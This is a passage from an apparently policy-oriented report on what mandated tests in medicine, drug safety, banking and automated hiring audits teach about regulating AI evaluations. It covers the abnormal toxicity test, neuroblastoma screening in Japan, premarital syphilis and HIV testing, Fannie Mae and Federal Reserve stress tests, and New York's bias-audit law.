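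WHO had expressed doubts even earlier. Its requirements for blood products, revised in 1992, described the test as having "very limited quality control value". From 2000 it let national regulators waive the test for some vaccines once a manufacturer had shown consistent production. But its expert committee on biological products did not drop the test from all future recommendations until 2018, when it also advised readers to disregard the test in the old ones. *Removal of the innocuity test from The International Pharmacopoeia and WHO recommendations* (Lei, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) describes how a second committee removed it from WHO's antibiotic standards in October 2019. WHO's decision probably influenced national rules. *Integrating 3Rs approaches in WHO guidelines for the batch release testing* describes a survey in which 9 of 13 national regulators said their guidance on batch testing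 followed WHO's.

Concern for animal welfare helped to keep the test under discussion throughout. Krämer and colleagues cited it alongside drug safety, and European policy already favoured replacing animal tests where possible. As a result, the companies that paid for the test were not its only opponents. Regulators could also present its removal as a gain for animals, which is easier to defend in public than a saving for drug companies. An AI evaluation that had stopped working would have no group like animal welfare advocates campaigning against it.

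### Who still wanted it

Hardly anyone seems to have argued that the test worked well. Its defenders worried mainly about countries and companies with weaker manufacturing controls. In 2016 an international conference of drug regulators advised WHO to consider dropping the test as a condition for releasing vaccine batches, but to encourage countries to keep some capacity to run it. That year WHO's committee left the decision to national regulators because manufacturing quality varied so much between countries. Even Kumar and colleagues, who want the test deleted worldwide, suggest letting national laboratories use it on the first few batches from a new manufacturer.

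The German analysis doesn't fully answer this concern, because its results came largely from established companies with modern controls. A factory without such controls is more likely to produce a badly contaminated batch, and the seven animals might well react to it. But the test would miss many weaker contaminants, and a regulator that relied on it might put off inspecting the factory. The argument for keeping the test is therefore strongest if it is a temporary measure for new manufacturers, and it gives little support for testing every batch from an experienced one.

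Fewer countries now require the test. Lei and colleagues report that Canada decided to stop requiring it, and that Brazil, Argentina and South Africa had dropped it for at least some purposes by 2020. Japan had removed it for all products by March 2023, according to *Conference report WHO informal consultation on the draft WHO Guideline*. India still required it for some blood products, enzymes and hormones in late 2024, but Das (2025), in *Path To Remove and Replace Safety Testing In India*, counts its removal among the country's recent reforms. Kumar and colleagues listed China and Russia as still requiring the test in November 2024, and it is unclear whether either had dropped it by 2026. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey in which many manufacturers said they were still running the test, three years after WHO had abandoned it, because some countries where they sold their products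 required it.

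## Mass medical screening: neuroblastoma in Japan and premarital blood tests in the United States

German officials reviewing the abnormal toxicity test could see from their own records that no batch had ever failed, a sign that the test might be unnecessary. Screening programmes for people seldom produce such a sign, because they keep finding cases. For almost twenty years Japan tested babies' urine for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, and doctors found hundreds of tumours. Most of the children survived, so the programme looked like a success until researchers abroad compared tested children with untested ones. Many American states required engaged couples to take a blood test for syphilis long after it had stopped finding many cases, but Illinois dropped its premarital HIV test in under two years.

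### How many positive results are real

A screening test looks for disease in people who have no symptoms. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The chance that a child with a positive result is ill depends on both numbers and on how common the disease is.

A hypothetical country tests 1 million infants for a cancer that affects 1 in 7,000, the frequency of neuroblastoma given by Hisashige (2014) in *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%.

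| Invented example | Has the cancer | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tests positive | 114 | 1,000 | 1,114 |
| Tests negative | 29 | 998,857 | 998,886 |
| Total | 143 | 999,857 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one positive result in ten is correct, even though the test gives a false alarm to just one healthy family in a thousand. If the cancer were a hundred times as common, 92% of the positives would be correct. An unchanged screening test can therefore become less useful over the years if the disease becomes rarer.

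In actual neuroblastoma screening programmes, the share of positive results that were correct varied widely. It was 8.4% in Germany and 52% in another programme, according to Cigna's *Neuroblastoma Screening*, a copy of a US National Cancer Institute summary. Doctors generally monitored children with false positives for a long time before they could tell the parents that there was no cancer.

### How survival can rise when nobody is saved

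Doctors usually measure survival from the date of diagnosis. A child who is diagnosed when a tumour causes symptoms at the age of two, and who dies at four, survives for two years by this measure. If a urine test had found the same tumour at six months and treatment had achieved nothing, the child would still have died at four, but measured survival would have been three and a half years. This apparent gain from earlier diagnosis is called lead-time bias. Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* recommends comparing children by date of birth instead, which removes the bias.

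Screening can also cause overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have harmed the patient. Some neuroblastomas in infants disappear by themselves and would go unnoticed without a test. If 100 children in a city develop the cancer and 83 die, the survival rate is 17%. If screening then finds harmless tumours in 200 more children but prevents none of the 83 deaths, the survival rate rises to 72% (217 of 300).

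Doctors in Kyoto reported almost exactly those percentages. The city began testing infants in 1973, and a 1984 study found that survival among neuroblastoma patients had risen from 17.1% to 72.2% (Katanoda, 2016, *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*). Overdiagnosis may not explain the whole rise, since treatment was also improving, but the survival figures could not show whether screening had saved anyone.

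### Japan's national programme

Neuroblastoma is a cancer that grows from immature nerve tissue. Most of the tumours release chemicals that break down into two substances measurable in urine, and children diagnosed in infancy do much better than older ones, so testing infants' urine at six months seemed sensible. Japan extended the test nationwide in the mid-1980s, and by 1997 it reached 87% of infants, or 1.04 million a year.

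Nobody had checked beforehand whether the test reduced deaths in a whole population. *Neuroblastoma trends in Osaka, Japan, and Great Britain 1970-1994* (Honjo, Doran and colleagues, 2003) adds that Japan had no national registry of childhood cancer that could be used to check afterwards. Neuroblastoma killed fewer than 100 Japanese children a year, so even decades of data from a single city might have included too few deaths to settle the question.

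*Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months* (Ioka, Inoue and colleagues, 2016) reports figures from Osaka's cancer registry. Diagnoses before the first birthday rose from 3.0 per 100,000 births among children born in 1975–79 to 17.6 among those born in 1988–2003. Diagnoses between the ages of two and four also rose, from 3.2 to 4.9 per 100,000 births, though they should have fallen if the test had been catching dangerous tumours early. During the 1990s, a study in Sapporo found that deaths had fallen since screening began, while one in Osaka found little effect.

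### The comparisons in Quebec and Germany

Quebec offered the test to its infants as an experiment, at three weeks and again at six months. Researchers screened about 440,000 babies between 1989 and 1994 and compared the province with parts of North America that had no screening, including Ontario and Minnesota. According to the interim results in Van Hoff's *Should We Screen Newborns for Neuroblastoma?*, Quebec had about twice as many cases as expected, but nearly all the extra ones were at an early stage, and advanced cancers were as common as elsewhere. Of 55 children diagnosed later, 52 had passed the test.

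This suggests that the test mostly found tumours of a different kind from those that kill. Many of the tumours it found would have gone away on their own, and it often could not detect the dangerous ones in the first months of life. The final results appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in April 2002. Over nine years, the death rate in Quebec was essentially the same as in the unscreened populations, according to Science News' *No benefit from screening*.

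In a larger German study in the same issue, *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002), researchers offered children a urine test at about twelve months in some states and used other states as controls. Nearly 1.5 million children took the test. The death rate from neuroblastoma was 1.2 per 100,000 children in the control area and about a tenth higher among screened children, a difference well within chance. Advanced cancers were equally common in both groups. The researchers estimated that screening had overdiagnosed 7 children per 100,000, or about 100 in all. Some children in the two studies had surgery or chemotherapy they did not need.

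Neither study randomised individual children, and defenders of the Japanese programme found weaknesses in both. Hisashige points out that Quebec's first-stage test was less accurate than the one Japan had used since about 1990. The German screening areas were mainly in the former West Germany and the control areas mainly in the former East, where doctors may have diagnosed or recorded the cancer differently. These objections are fair, but the two studies both found many extra diagnoses and no fewer deaths, even though they used different tests, ages and control groups.

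### Japan stops, and its own studies disagree

A committee convened by Japan's health ministry in May 2003 concluded three months later that neuroblastoma screening should stop for the time being. Most municipalities stopped testing within the following year, according to *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality* (Katanoda, Hayashi and colleagues, 2009).

Meanwhile, a ministry-funded research group was getting the opposite result, with 72% fewer neuroblastoma deaths among screened children than among unscreened children. However, only about 10% of children had missed the test, and they might have been more likely to die of any cause. The group planned to check this by comparing deaths from all causes, but Katanoda reports that the ministry did not allow it to use death certificates for this, so it never made the comparison. That comparison might have explained why the Japanese result differed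 from the foreign evidence the ministry had acted on.

In 2008 a team led by Eiso Hiyama published a study in the Lancet that compared millions of Japanese children born before and after screening began. The risk of dying of neuroblastoma was 27% lower under the older urine test and 47% lower under the newer one than before screening. Hiroshima University (2008) announced that the programme had halved deaths, and noted that the government had suspended it without waiting for an analysis of Japanese data.

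A comparison between periods cannot separate the effect of screening from that of other improvements made in the meantime. In Osaka, five-year survival among patients aged 2 to 14, most of whom were too old to have been diagnosed through the infant test, rose from 16% in 1975–84 to 52% in 1985–2003, and then to 77% in 2004–07, after screening had ended. Better treatment could therefore explain much of the fall in deaths that the Lancet study found.

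Hisashige avoided that problem by comparing screened and unscreened children from the same areas and years, 4.31 million of them in 25 prefectures. The death rate from neuroblastoma was 45% lower in the screened group. But the difference amounts to only about nine deaths, because the unscreened group had 17 and would have had about 8 at the screened group's rate. If families who skipped the test also tended to wait longer before taking a sick child to the doctor, that could explain some or all of the difference.

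By Hisashige's figures, screening added roughly 93 diagnoses per million children and was associated with about 15 fewer deaths per million. If screening prevented those deaths, about six extra children were diagnosed with cancer for each death avoided. Many parents might accept that trade-off, so the case for the programme depends on whether screening did prevent the deaths.

Deaths from neuroblastoma after the halt suggest that screening probably had not saved lives. Katanoda and colleagues found no significant rise in national deaths up to 2006, though that was too soon to be sure. In Osaka the death rate was 2.7 per million children in both 2000–04 and 2005–09, while diagnoses in infants fell almost to their level before screening. But these rates are based on only 15 deaths in the earlier period and 14 in the later one, so screening may still have had a modest benefit.

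Some screening remained. Health centres in part of Osaka prefecture offered a test at 18 months, when it might catch more of the dangerous tumours. *Results of mass screening for neuroblastoma in 18-month-old infants in Osaka area* reports that 14 of the 142,423 children tested between 2004 and 2017 had the cancer, but doctors classed only two of them as high risk.

Canada and the United States considered similar programmes in the 1980s but waited for evidence. According to a later Canadian estimate reported by HealthDay, waiting saved the two countries $574.1 million and spared more than 9,200 children unnecessary treatment between 1989 and 2002. Japan could have run the same kind of comparison in the 1970s, when only Kyoto was screening, without withdrawing the test from anyone.

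### Syphilis tests before marriage

Syphilis was common and frightening in the 1930s, and American health officials saw the marriage licence as a chance to find people who had it. States began to require couples to show that a blood test had found no infectious syphilis. Time's *Syphilis Tests* reported that in early results from New York City, 358 of 26,646 premarital tests (1.34%) were positive. *A test before marriage* (Nafziger, 2013) says officials had believed that at least a tenth of the city's population was infected.

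The premarital blood test laws had problems from the start. *Wassermann Before Wedding Bells*, a history of the period from 1937 to 1950, recounts that couples hurried to marry before a law took effect or crossed into a state without one. Doctors found the blood tests hard to interpret and disagreed about when syphilis counted as communicable. The laws nevertheless seemed popular, and most lasted more than thirty years.

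Penicillin then made syphilis curable and much rarer. *Repeal of mandated premarital tests for syphilis* (Felman, 1981) reviewed the results for 1978, when 44 states still required the test by its count. Only one test in 8,461 revealed infectious syphilis. New York's early figure of one in 74 is not strictly comparable because it included every positive result. The nearly 4 million premarital tests accounted for 1.27% of the positive tests for infectious syphilis in those states. Mental Floss puts the national cost at around $80 million for 456 cases, or about $175,000 each.

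Felman, who had already called for an end to the mandatory tests, also asked officials in charge of venereal disease control whether to keep or abolish them. Some specialists urged caution about abolishing the tests. Rothenberg, St John and Wiesner (1979), in *Premarital Syphilis Serologies*, agreed that screening low-risk groups made little sense but opposed a blanket end to premarital testing, since some places might still have enough syphilis to justify it. Kingon and Wiesner (1981), in *Premarital syphilis screening*, cited a study in which a third of patients with secondary syphilis were diagnosed only because of a routine blood test, but conceded that the contribution of premarital tests was less certain.

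Repeal took four more decades. New York dropped its test in 1985. Connecticut kept its requirement longer, and the syphilis test there cost about $30, while women paid $70 more for a mandatory rubella (German measles) test, according to Ranelli (2003), in *Mandatory Premarital HIV Testing*, a report for the state's legislature. The rubella test gave the requirement another purpose, because rubella can damage a fetus. Montana was the last state to require any premarital blood test. It let couples opt out of the rubella test from 2007 and abolished the requirement in 2019, according to the Mises Institute (2019), a libertarian think tank.

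### Illinois tries the same with HIV

*Mandatory Premarital HIV Testing*, by Closen, Gamrath and Hopkins, recounts that more than thirty states considered requiring an HIV test before marriage in the 1980s. Only Illinois and Louisiana put such a requirement into practice. Texas and Missouri passed laws that would take effect only under certain conditions. Texas would require testing only if 0.83% of the general population had HIV. The state never reached that level, and it repealed the law in 1989 without ever having to test anyone under it.

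The Illinois law took effect on 1 January 1988. It required both partners to take an HIV test, at their own expense, in the 30 days before applying for a marriage licence, and a doctor had to certify that each knew the other's result. Couples could marry regardless of the results. The Los Angeles Times article *Couples Rush to Wed, Avoid Test for AIDS* reported that officials expected to find 80 to 400 infected people among 200,000 tested each year.

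Bernard Turnock, Illinois's health director, and his colleague Kelly published the results of the state's first six months of premarital HIV testing in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1989. Of 70,846 people tested, eight had HIV. At that rate, 200,000 tests would have found 23. The testing cost $2.5 million, or $312,000 per case, compared with $2,000 per case in the health department's ordinary testing and counselling programme. Illinois also issued 22.5% fewer marriage licences than before.

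Many of the missing couples had married elsewhere. Jack McKillip of Southern Illinois University studied the whole period the law was in force and found that marriages fell by about 14% in Illinois and rose markedly in Wisconsin, Indiana and Missouri. States that did not border Illinois saw no major change. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Test Rule Brings 14% Drop in Illinois Marriages* reports that McKillip thought couples left because they were afraid of the test. He doubted that they left to save money, because the test cost between $20 and $60 per couple, while a Wisconsin licence cost up to $45 more than an Illinois one and couples also had to pay for the journey.

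Governor James Thompson signed the repeal in September 1989. In *Thompson repeals unpopular premarital AIDS testing law* (1989), the journalist Don Thompson named Turnock, the American Medical Association and the US surgeon general among the law's critics. Louisiana had repealed its law in 1988, after six months of testing found a handful of cases among about 15,000 people.

### Why one test lasted decades and the other 20 months

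The syphilis test and the HIV test found cases at almost the same rate.

| | Syphilis test, 1978 | Illinois HIV test, first half of 1988 |
|---|---:|---:|
| People tested | Nearly 4 million | 70,846 |
| Cases found | 456 | 8 |
| Yield | 1 in 8,461 | 1 in 8,856 |
| Cost per case found | About $175,000 | $312,000 |

Prices rose by about 80% between 1978 and 1988, so the real cost per case was similar as well. Finding a syphilis case was arguably worth more, because penicillin cured syphilis and doctors in 1988 had no cure for HIV. That may justify keeping the syphilis test somewhat longer, but it hardly justifies keeping it for forty years.

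The timing of the burden probably mattered more. In Illinois, couples who had expected to need only a licence had to arrange a frightening test, and within weeks many went to another state. The fall in the number of licences issued was easy to count. By 1978 most couples had grown up expecting a blood test before marriage. It cost about $20, and they had little reason to campaign against it once they had married.

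The syphilis laws did affect couples, but economists measured the effect only after nearly all the laws had been repealed. States dropped their blood tests in different years between 1980 and 2008, so *Changing the Price of Marriage* (Buckles, Guldi and Price, 2011) could compare the change in marriage licences in each repealing state with the change over the same years in states whose rules had stayed the same. The requirement was associated with 6.1% fewer licences.

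Japan had the opposite difficulty. Almost every infant was screened, and the few exceptions were too unusual to make a good comparison group. The Japanese government had to rely on studies from Germany and Quebec, which compared screened infants with populations deliberately left unscreened. Frontier AI may offer even fewer comparisons, because developers sell much the same models around the world. A country that requires no evaluations still receives models tested to satisfy another country's law, so it cannot serve as a control group as Ontario did for Quebec.

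A review can also begin without foreign evidence or angry couples if somebody has the job of starting it, as Britain's standing committee on screening does. Without someone in that role, even a premarital HIV test can become routine. *Premarital HIV testing in Malaysia* describes interviews with health officials, religious leaders and people living with HIV. Some of those with HIV supported the test as a way for people to learn their status. A health ministry official told the researchers that it was "just like other screening that we do".

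## Financial stress tests: Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the large banks

A financial stress test estimates whether a company would survive a hypothetical recession, so nobody can check the result until a real one arrives. From 2002, US law required such a test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of American mortgage lending. By their own reported figures, both passed every quarter until June 2008. That September, the government took them over because they were insolvent.

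### From an imagined recession to a pass mark

Capital is what a company owns minus what it owes, and losses reduce it. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $10 billion of capital. The regulator imagines a downturn, perhaps with unemployment at 10% and house prices down by 30%. A statistical model built from the records of past borrowers then estimates how many of today's borrowers would stop paying. If 6% did, and the bank recovered half of what they owed, it would lose $3 billion. Ignoring any income, that would leave $7 billion of capital, or 7% of its loans, so the bank would pass if the pass mark were 4.5%.

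The result depends heavily on the model. If four times as many borrowers defaulted in that downturn as the model predicts, the bank would lose $12 billion and be insolvent despite passing the test.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, follows the same steps each year with far more detailed models. Its June 2026 test assumed that unemployment would rise to 10%, house prices would fall by 30% and share prices by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculated that the 32 banks tested would lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% of risk-weighted assets, and every bank would stay above the required 4.5%.

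### A model written into regulation

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them, so they bear the loss when homeowners default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to set their capital requirement with a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the rule. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) recounts that the result was hailed as "state of the art". Three economists, writing in a series published by Fannie Mae, concluded that the risk of insolvency for companies meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

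To pass, each company needed enough capital to last through ten years of bad conditions. The law specified how far interest rates would rise or fall. It also required OFHEO to base mortgage losses on the worst seen in any sizeable region, and OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The test assumed that house prices would move as they had in the surrounding region from 1984 to 1993.

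OFHEO's equations predicted defaults from facts such as the age of a loan, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. OFHEO estimated the equations from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, and published every equation and number in the regulation. It did not re-estimate them while the rule was in force.

During those years, lenders came to rely on credit scores, which the equations left out, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought more loans made to borrowers who had given little proof of income. Old patterns of default also changed. In data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60%. In newer data, the ratio had reached 16 by the end of 2008.

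Frame and colleagues tested how much this mattered for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They ran OFHEO's equations with the house prices and interest rates that occurred, so a failure to foresee the crash could not explain any error. The equations predicted that only about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, four to five times as high.

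The researchers then re-estimated the equations every quarter, using only loan records from the preceding seven years. This alone cut the errors after 2006 by about half. In a third version, they added credit scores, proof of income, local unemployment and more detailed house prices. They ran all three versions through OFHEO's imagined downturn and compared the expected losses with the simple legal minimum for guarantees, 45 cents of capital for every $100 of loans.

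| Version of the test | When expected losses first exceeded the 45-cent minimum | Expected loss per $100 of loans at the takeover |
|---|---|---:|
| OFHEO's published equations | Third quarter of 2008 | $0.51 |
| Same equations, re-estimated each quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | $1.70 |
| Re-estimated, with the extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | $3.70 |

The published equations first produced a warning in the quarter when the government took over. Updating them would have produced it nine months earlier, and adding the new variables would have done so more than a year earlier. The version with the new variables may look better than anything OFHEO would have built, because the researchers chose those variables after the crisis, but the updated version required only newer data.

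Besides using old equations, OFHEO's test assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, when they actually fell by almost 18%. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for this, since few people expected so large a fall, and a test severe enough to rule out any failure might not be worthwhile. They do criticise the assumption that prices would rise slightly for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default. With the actual fall in prices and the best equations, the test would have shown a shortfall in the third quarter of 2006.

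Even a warning in 2007 would have been late, because the test covered only loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have counted them. Congress's audit office had advised in 2002 against including future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative. A warning in 2007 would also have forced the companies to raise a lot of capital quickly or lend less, which could have made the crisis worse.

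### Why OFHEO left the equations alone

The 1992 law required OFHEO to consult the public on the test and to describe it in enough detail for anybody with the data to run it. The agency's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". The companies needed to work out how much capital they had to hold, and investors needed to be able to check. These were good reasons for openness, but the requirements also meant that any important change needed another proposal, another round of comments, clearance by other agencies and republication.

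Changing the test was also politically dangerous for OFHEO. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Congress set OFHEO's budget every year, and after the agency investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, the initial 2005 budget authorisation made its funding conditional on replacing its director. Frame and colleagues infer that OFHEO's staff were reluctant to propose anything that might hurt the companies. The agency issued technical amendments to the capital rule in December 2006 but left the default equations unchanged.

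The results gave OFHEO little reason to re-examine the test. For 24 quarters both companies reported much more capital than the test required. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of its assets from 2003 to 2007, while the simple legal minimum, which needed no model, was between 3% and 4.5%. The test therefore never forced either company to hold more capital than it would have held anyway. The reported figures were also unreliable. After OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its accounts, the new figures showed it had fallen short of the simple minimum in 2002 and 2003.

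Frame and colleagues conclude that full disclosure turned the test into a "compliance exercise" and would have allowed the companies to take risks that the equations captured badly. Their calculations show the damage done by outdated equations, but not how much the companies exploited them.

### The large banks learn what to expect

The Federal Reserve's stress tests began in 2009 as an emergency measure. Officials examined the 19 largest US banking companies, and the Treasury offered money to those that needed more capital and could not raise it privately. Michael Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time and is now a Federal Reserve governor, describes that first test in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) as an ad hoc response to a loss of confidence in the banks. The Federal Reserve then made the tests annual, and Congress wrote stress testing into the Dodd-Frank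 Act, its main response to the financial crisis.

Within a few years the results had become easy to predict. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the published results of four rounds. Projected losses for banks tested in both 2013 and 2014 were "nearly perfectly correlated", so banks with large projected losses in one year had large ones in the next. They suggested that the tests may have become less informative and recommended more varied scenarios.

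Predictable results don't prove that a test has failed, because a bank whose risks stay the same should get a similar result each year. American Banker attributed the pattern partly to the banks' loans and investments having become more stable. But the Federal Reserve's hypothetical recessions were also similar, so a bank might look safe every year because it would survive that kind of recession, even if a different kind would ruin it. *Stress Tests and Policy* (Feldberg and Metrick, 2019) made a related proposal to use severe scenarios outside a crisis to learn about emerging risks.

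Pass rates have risen since the first test, when some of the 19 companies fell short. No bank failed the test in 2025, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, and none did in 2026. In the 2026 test, the banks' combined capital ratio would have had to fall five times as far as projected to reach the minimum. These results alone cannot show whether the banks are safe or the test is too easy.

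The fall in capital in the 2026 test was the smallest since the tests were reformed in 2020 (Campbell 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). The scenario had a milder recession than the previous year's, with the economy shrinking by 4.6% instead of 7.8%, but a steeper fall in commercial property prices, at 39% instead of 30%. The Federal Reserve attributed much of the improvement to higher projected interest income, which more than made up for larger loan losses.

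### Should banks see the test in advance?

The results matter even to a bank that passes, because they help to set its stress capital buffer, which is capital it must hold above the minimum. A bank with larger projected losses generally needs a larger buffer. Banks objected that they had too little say over the models and scenarios behind this requirement, and that it changed too much from year to year.

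That second complaint is consistent with the finding that results were predictable. If three banks are projected to lose $2 billion, $4 billion and $6 billion one year and $3 billion, $6 billion and $9 billion the next, the two sets of results are perfectly correlated. Yet every bank's projected losses have risen by half, and no bank could have predicted that increase without knowing how severe the new scenario would be.

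In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would change the tests, and banking groups sued it the same month. They argued that the scenarios should go through public consultation like other rules, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, agreed that reform was overdue. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes her complaint that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

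In April 2025 the Board proposed to average each bank's results over two years. In October it proposed to publish its models in full and to consult the public every year on the scenarios and any important change to the models. Governor Christopher Waller supported disclosure in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Waller, 2025). He thought it would make the Federal Reserve more accountable, build confidence that the process was fair, and bring in comments that would improve the models. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, had argued earlier that fears of banks gaming an open test were overstated.

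Barr voted against the changes and warned in an October 2025 statement of an "ossified exercise that will provide illusory comfort", partly because banks could game the test. Suppose two kinds of loan are equally risky, but the model predicts losses of 2% on one and 6% on the other. A bank that knows this can move its money into the first kind and reduce its buffer without becoming any safer, an example of Goodhart's law. If many banks did this, they would all hold the loans whose risk the model underestimates, and could get into trouble together.

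Barr also expected public consultation to slow changes to the test, and there is already some evidence of this. In February 2026 the Board kept the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. It ran the June test with largely unchanged models because the models were still out for consultation, and the results changed no bank's buffer. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called this the stagnation that disclosure was bound to cause. But the Board was consulting on all its models at once, and consulting on a few changes each year may take less time.

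The Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 29 September 2026, with Barr voting against, according to the Federal Reserve's voting record (2026). Bao Yilong (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the final rules closely follow the proposals. Averaging will begin in 2028, and the Federal Reserve expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much changing the total. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks instead of one, and the worse result will count. This makes it somewhat harder for banks to prepare for a single shock, though they will be able to comment on the scenarios beforehand.

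Averaging a bank's results over two years can delay a needed increase in its buffer. If the results called for 3% one year and 5% the next, the bank would have to hold only 4% in the second year. The average is fairer if the higher figure was a quirk of that year's scenario, but if the bank had become riskier, half of the increase would come a year late.

### Outdated tests and predictable tests

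OFHEO's equations would have gone out of date even if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had known nothing about them. Secrecy might have made the fault harder to find, since Frame and colleagues could re-examine the equations only because OFHEO had published them. Barr describes a different danger, that banks could learn to exploit even a test that used the latest data. Updating the equations every year would not prevent this if banks always saw the new version in time to adjust.

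The remedies conflict mainly when every change needs a long public procedure. A regulator might avoid some of this conflict by publishing each year's model after the test. Outsiders could then check the model, and banks would have to guess how it would change before the next test, though they could probably guess quite well if the changes were usually small.

Another option is to stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. Barr suggested this in September 2025, according to Banking Dive, and he would raise the ordinary minimum requirements to compensate. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants supervisors to use the test to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, Bao reports. Banks would have a weaker claim to see such a test in advance, because the result would not directly determine how much capital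 they had to hold. Supervisors could then change the test whenever they noticed a new risk, but a bank could more easily ignore a bad result.

AI regulators could face the same choice if a European standard ever set pass marks for frontier models. Developers could fairly ask to know in advance what tests their models had to pass, but they would also have a strong reason to train the models for those tests.

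## Required assessments of automated decisions in New York City and Canada

New York City and Canada's federal government were among the first to require assessments of automated decisions. New York City employers must hire an independent auditor each year to check their automated hiring tools for bias. Canadian federal departments must fill in a risk questionnaire before they let software make or support decisions about people. Both mandates deal with unfair treatment rather than catastrophe, and neither has a pass mark like the one in a bank stress test. But both have been in force long enough for there to be records of who complied and what reviewers asked.

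### What a bias audit measures

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an auditor, post a summary of the latest audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city passed the law in 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

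The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. Suppose a tool recommends 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 225 of 500 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination if the difference is too large to be chance. If the tool had recommended 12 of 20 white applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.75, but it would be very weak evidence of discrimination because the difference could easily be chance.

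Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

An impact ratio can also hide bias if the auditor calculates it across several jobs at once.

| Invented example | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warehouse job | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
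| Finance job | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures show perfect equality. Sarah Bana, a researcher quoted in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), found roughly this pattern in real hiring data. Her study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions. The company pymetrics screened all the applications using online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks.

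Over the whole data set, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above 0.8. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, about one in ten had a ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 and unlikely to be due to chance. About a quarter of applications from Black candidates went to these positions. According to Dunham, roughly 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the tool had treated them like the most favoured group.

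The data end in December 2022, before New York began enforcing the law, so they cannot show how well its audits work. But the city's rules let an employer pool its data with those of other employers that use the same vendor's model, which could hide bias in the same way. Bias can remain hidden even when a company tries to prevent it. The company in the study tried to remove bias from every model it built, and its own researchers had found nothing worrying in the combined figures.

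The ratio depends on which applicants the auditor counts. Only about 40% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had reported their race. New York's auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They may also exclude particular periods if they disclose the choice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 could still be fairer than the managers it replaced, but no law requires employers to publish the same figures for human recruiters.

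### 391 employers and 18 audits

About four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the search and a follow-up survey found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

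The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no hiring software or still been looking for an auditor. Others may have sent notices by email or put the audit on a page that the students missed. The city's rules also cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply.

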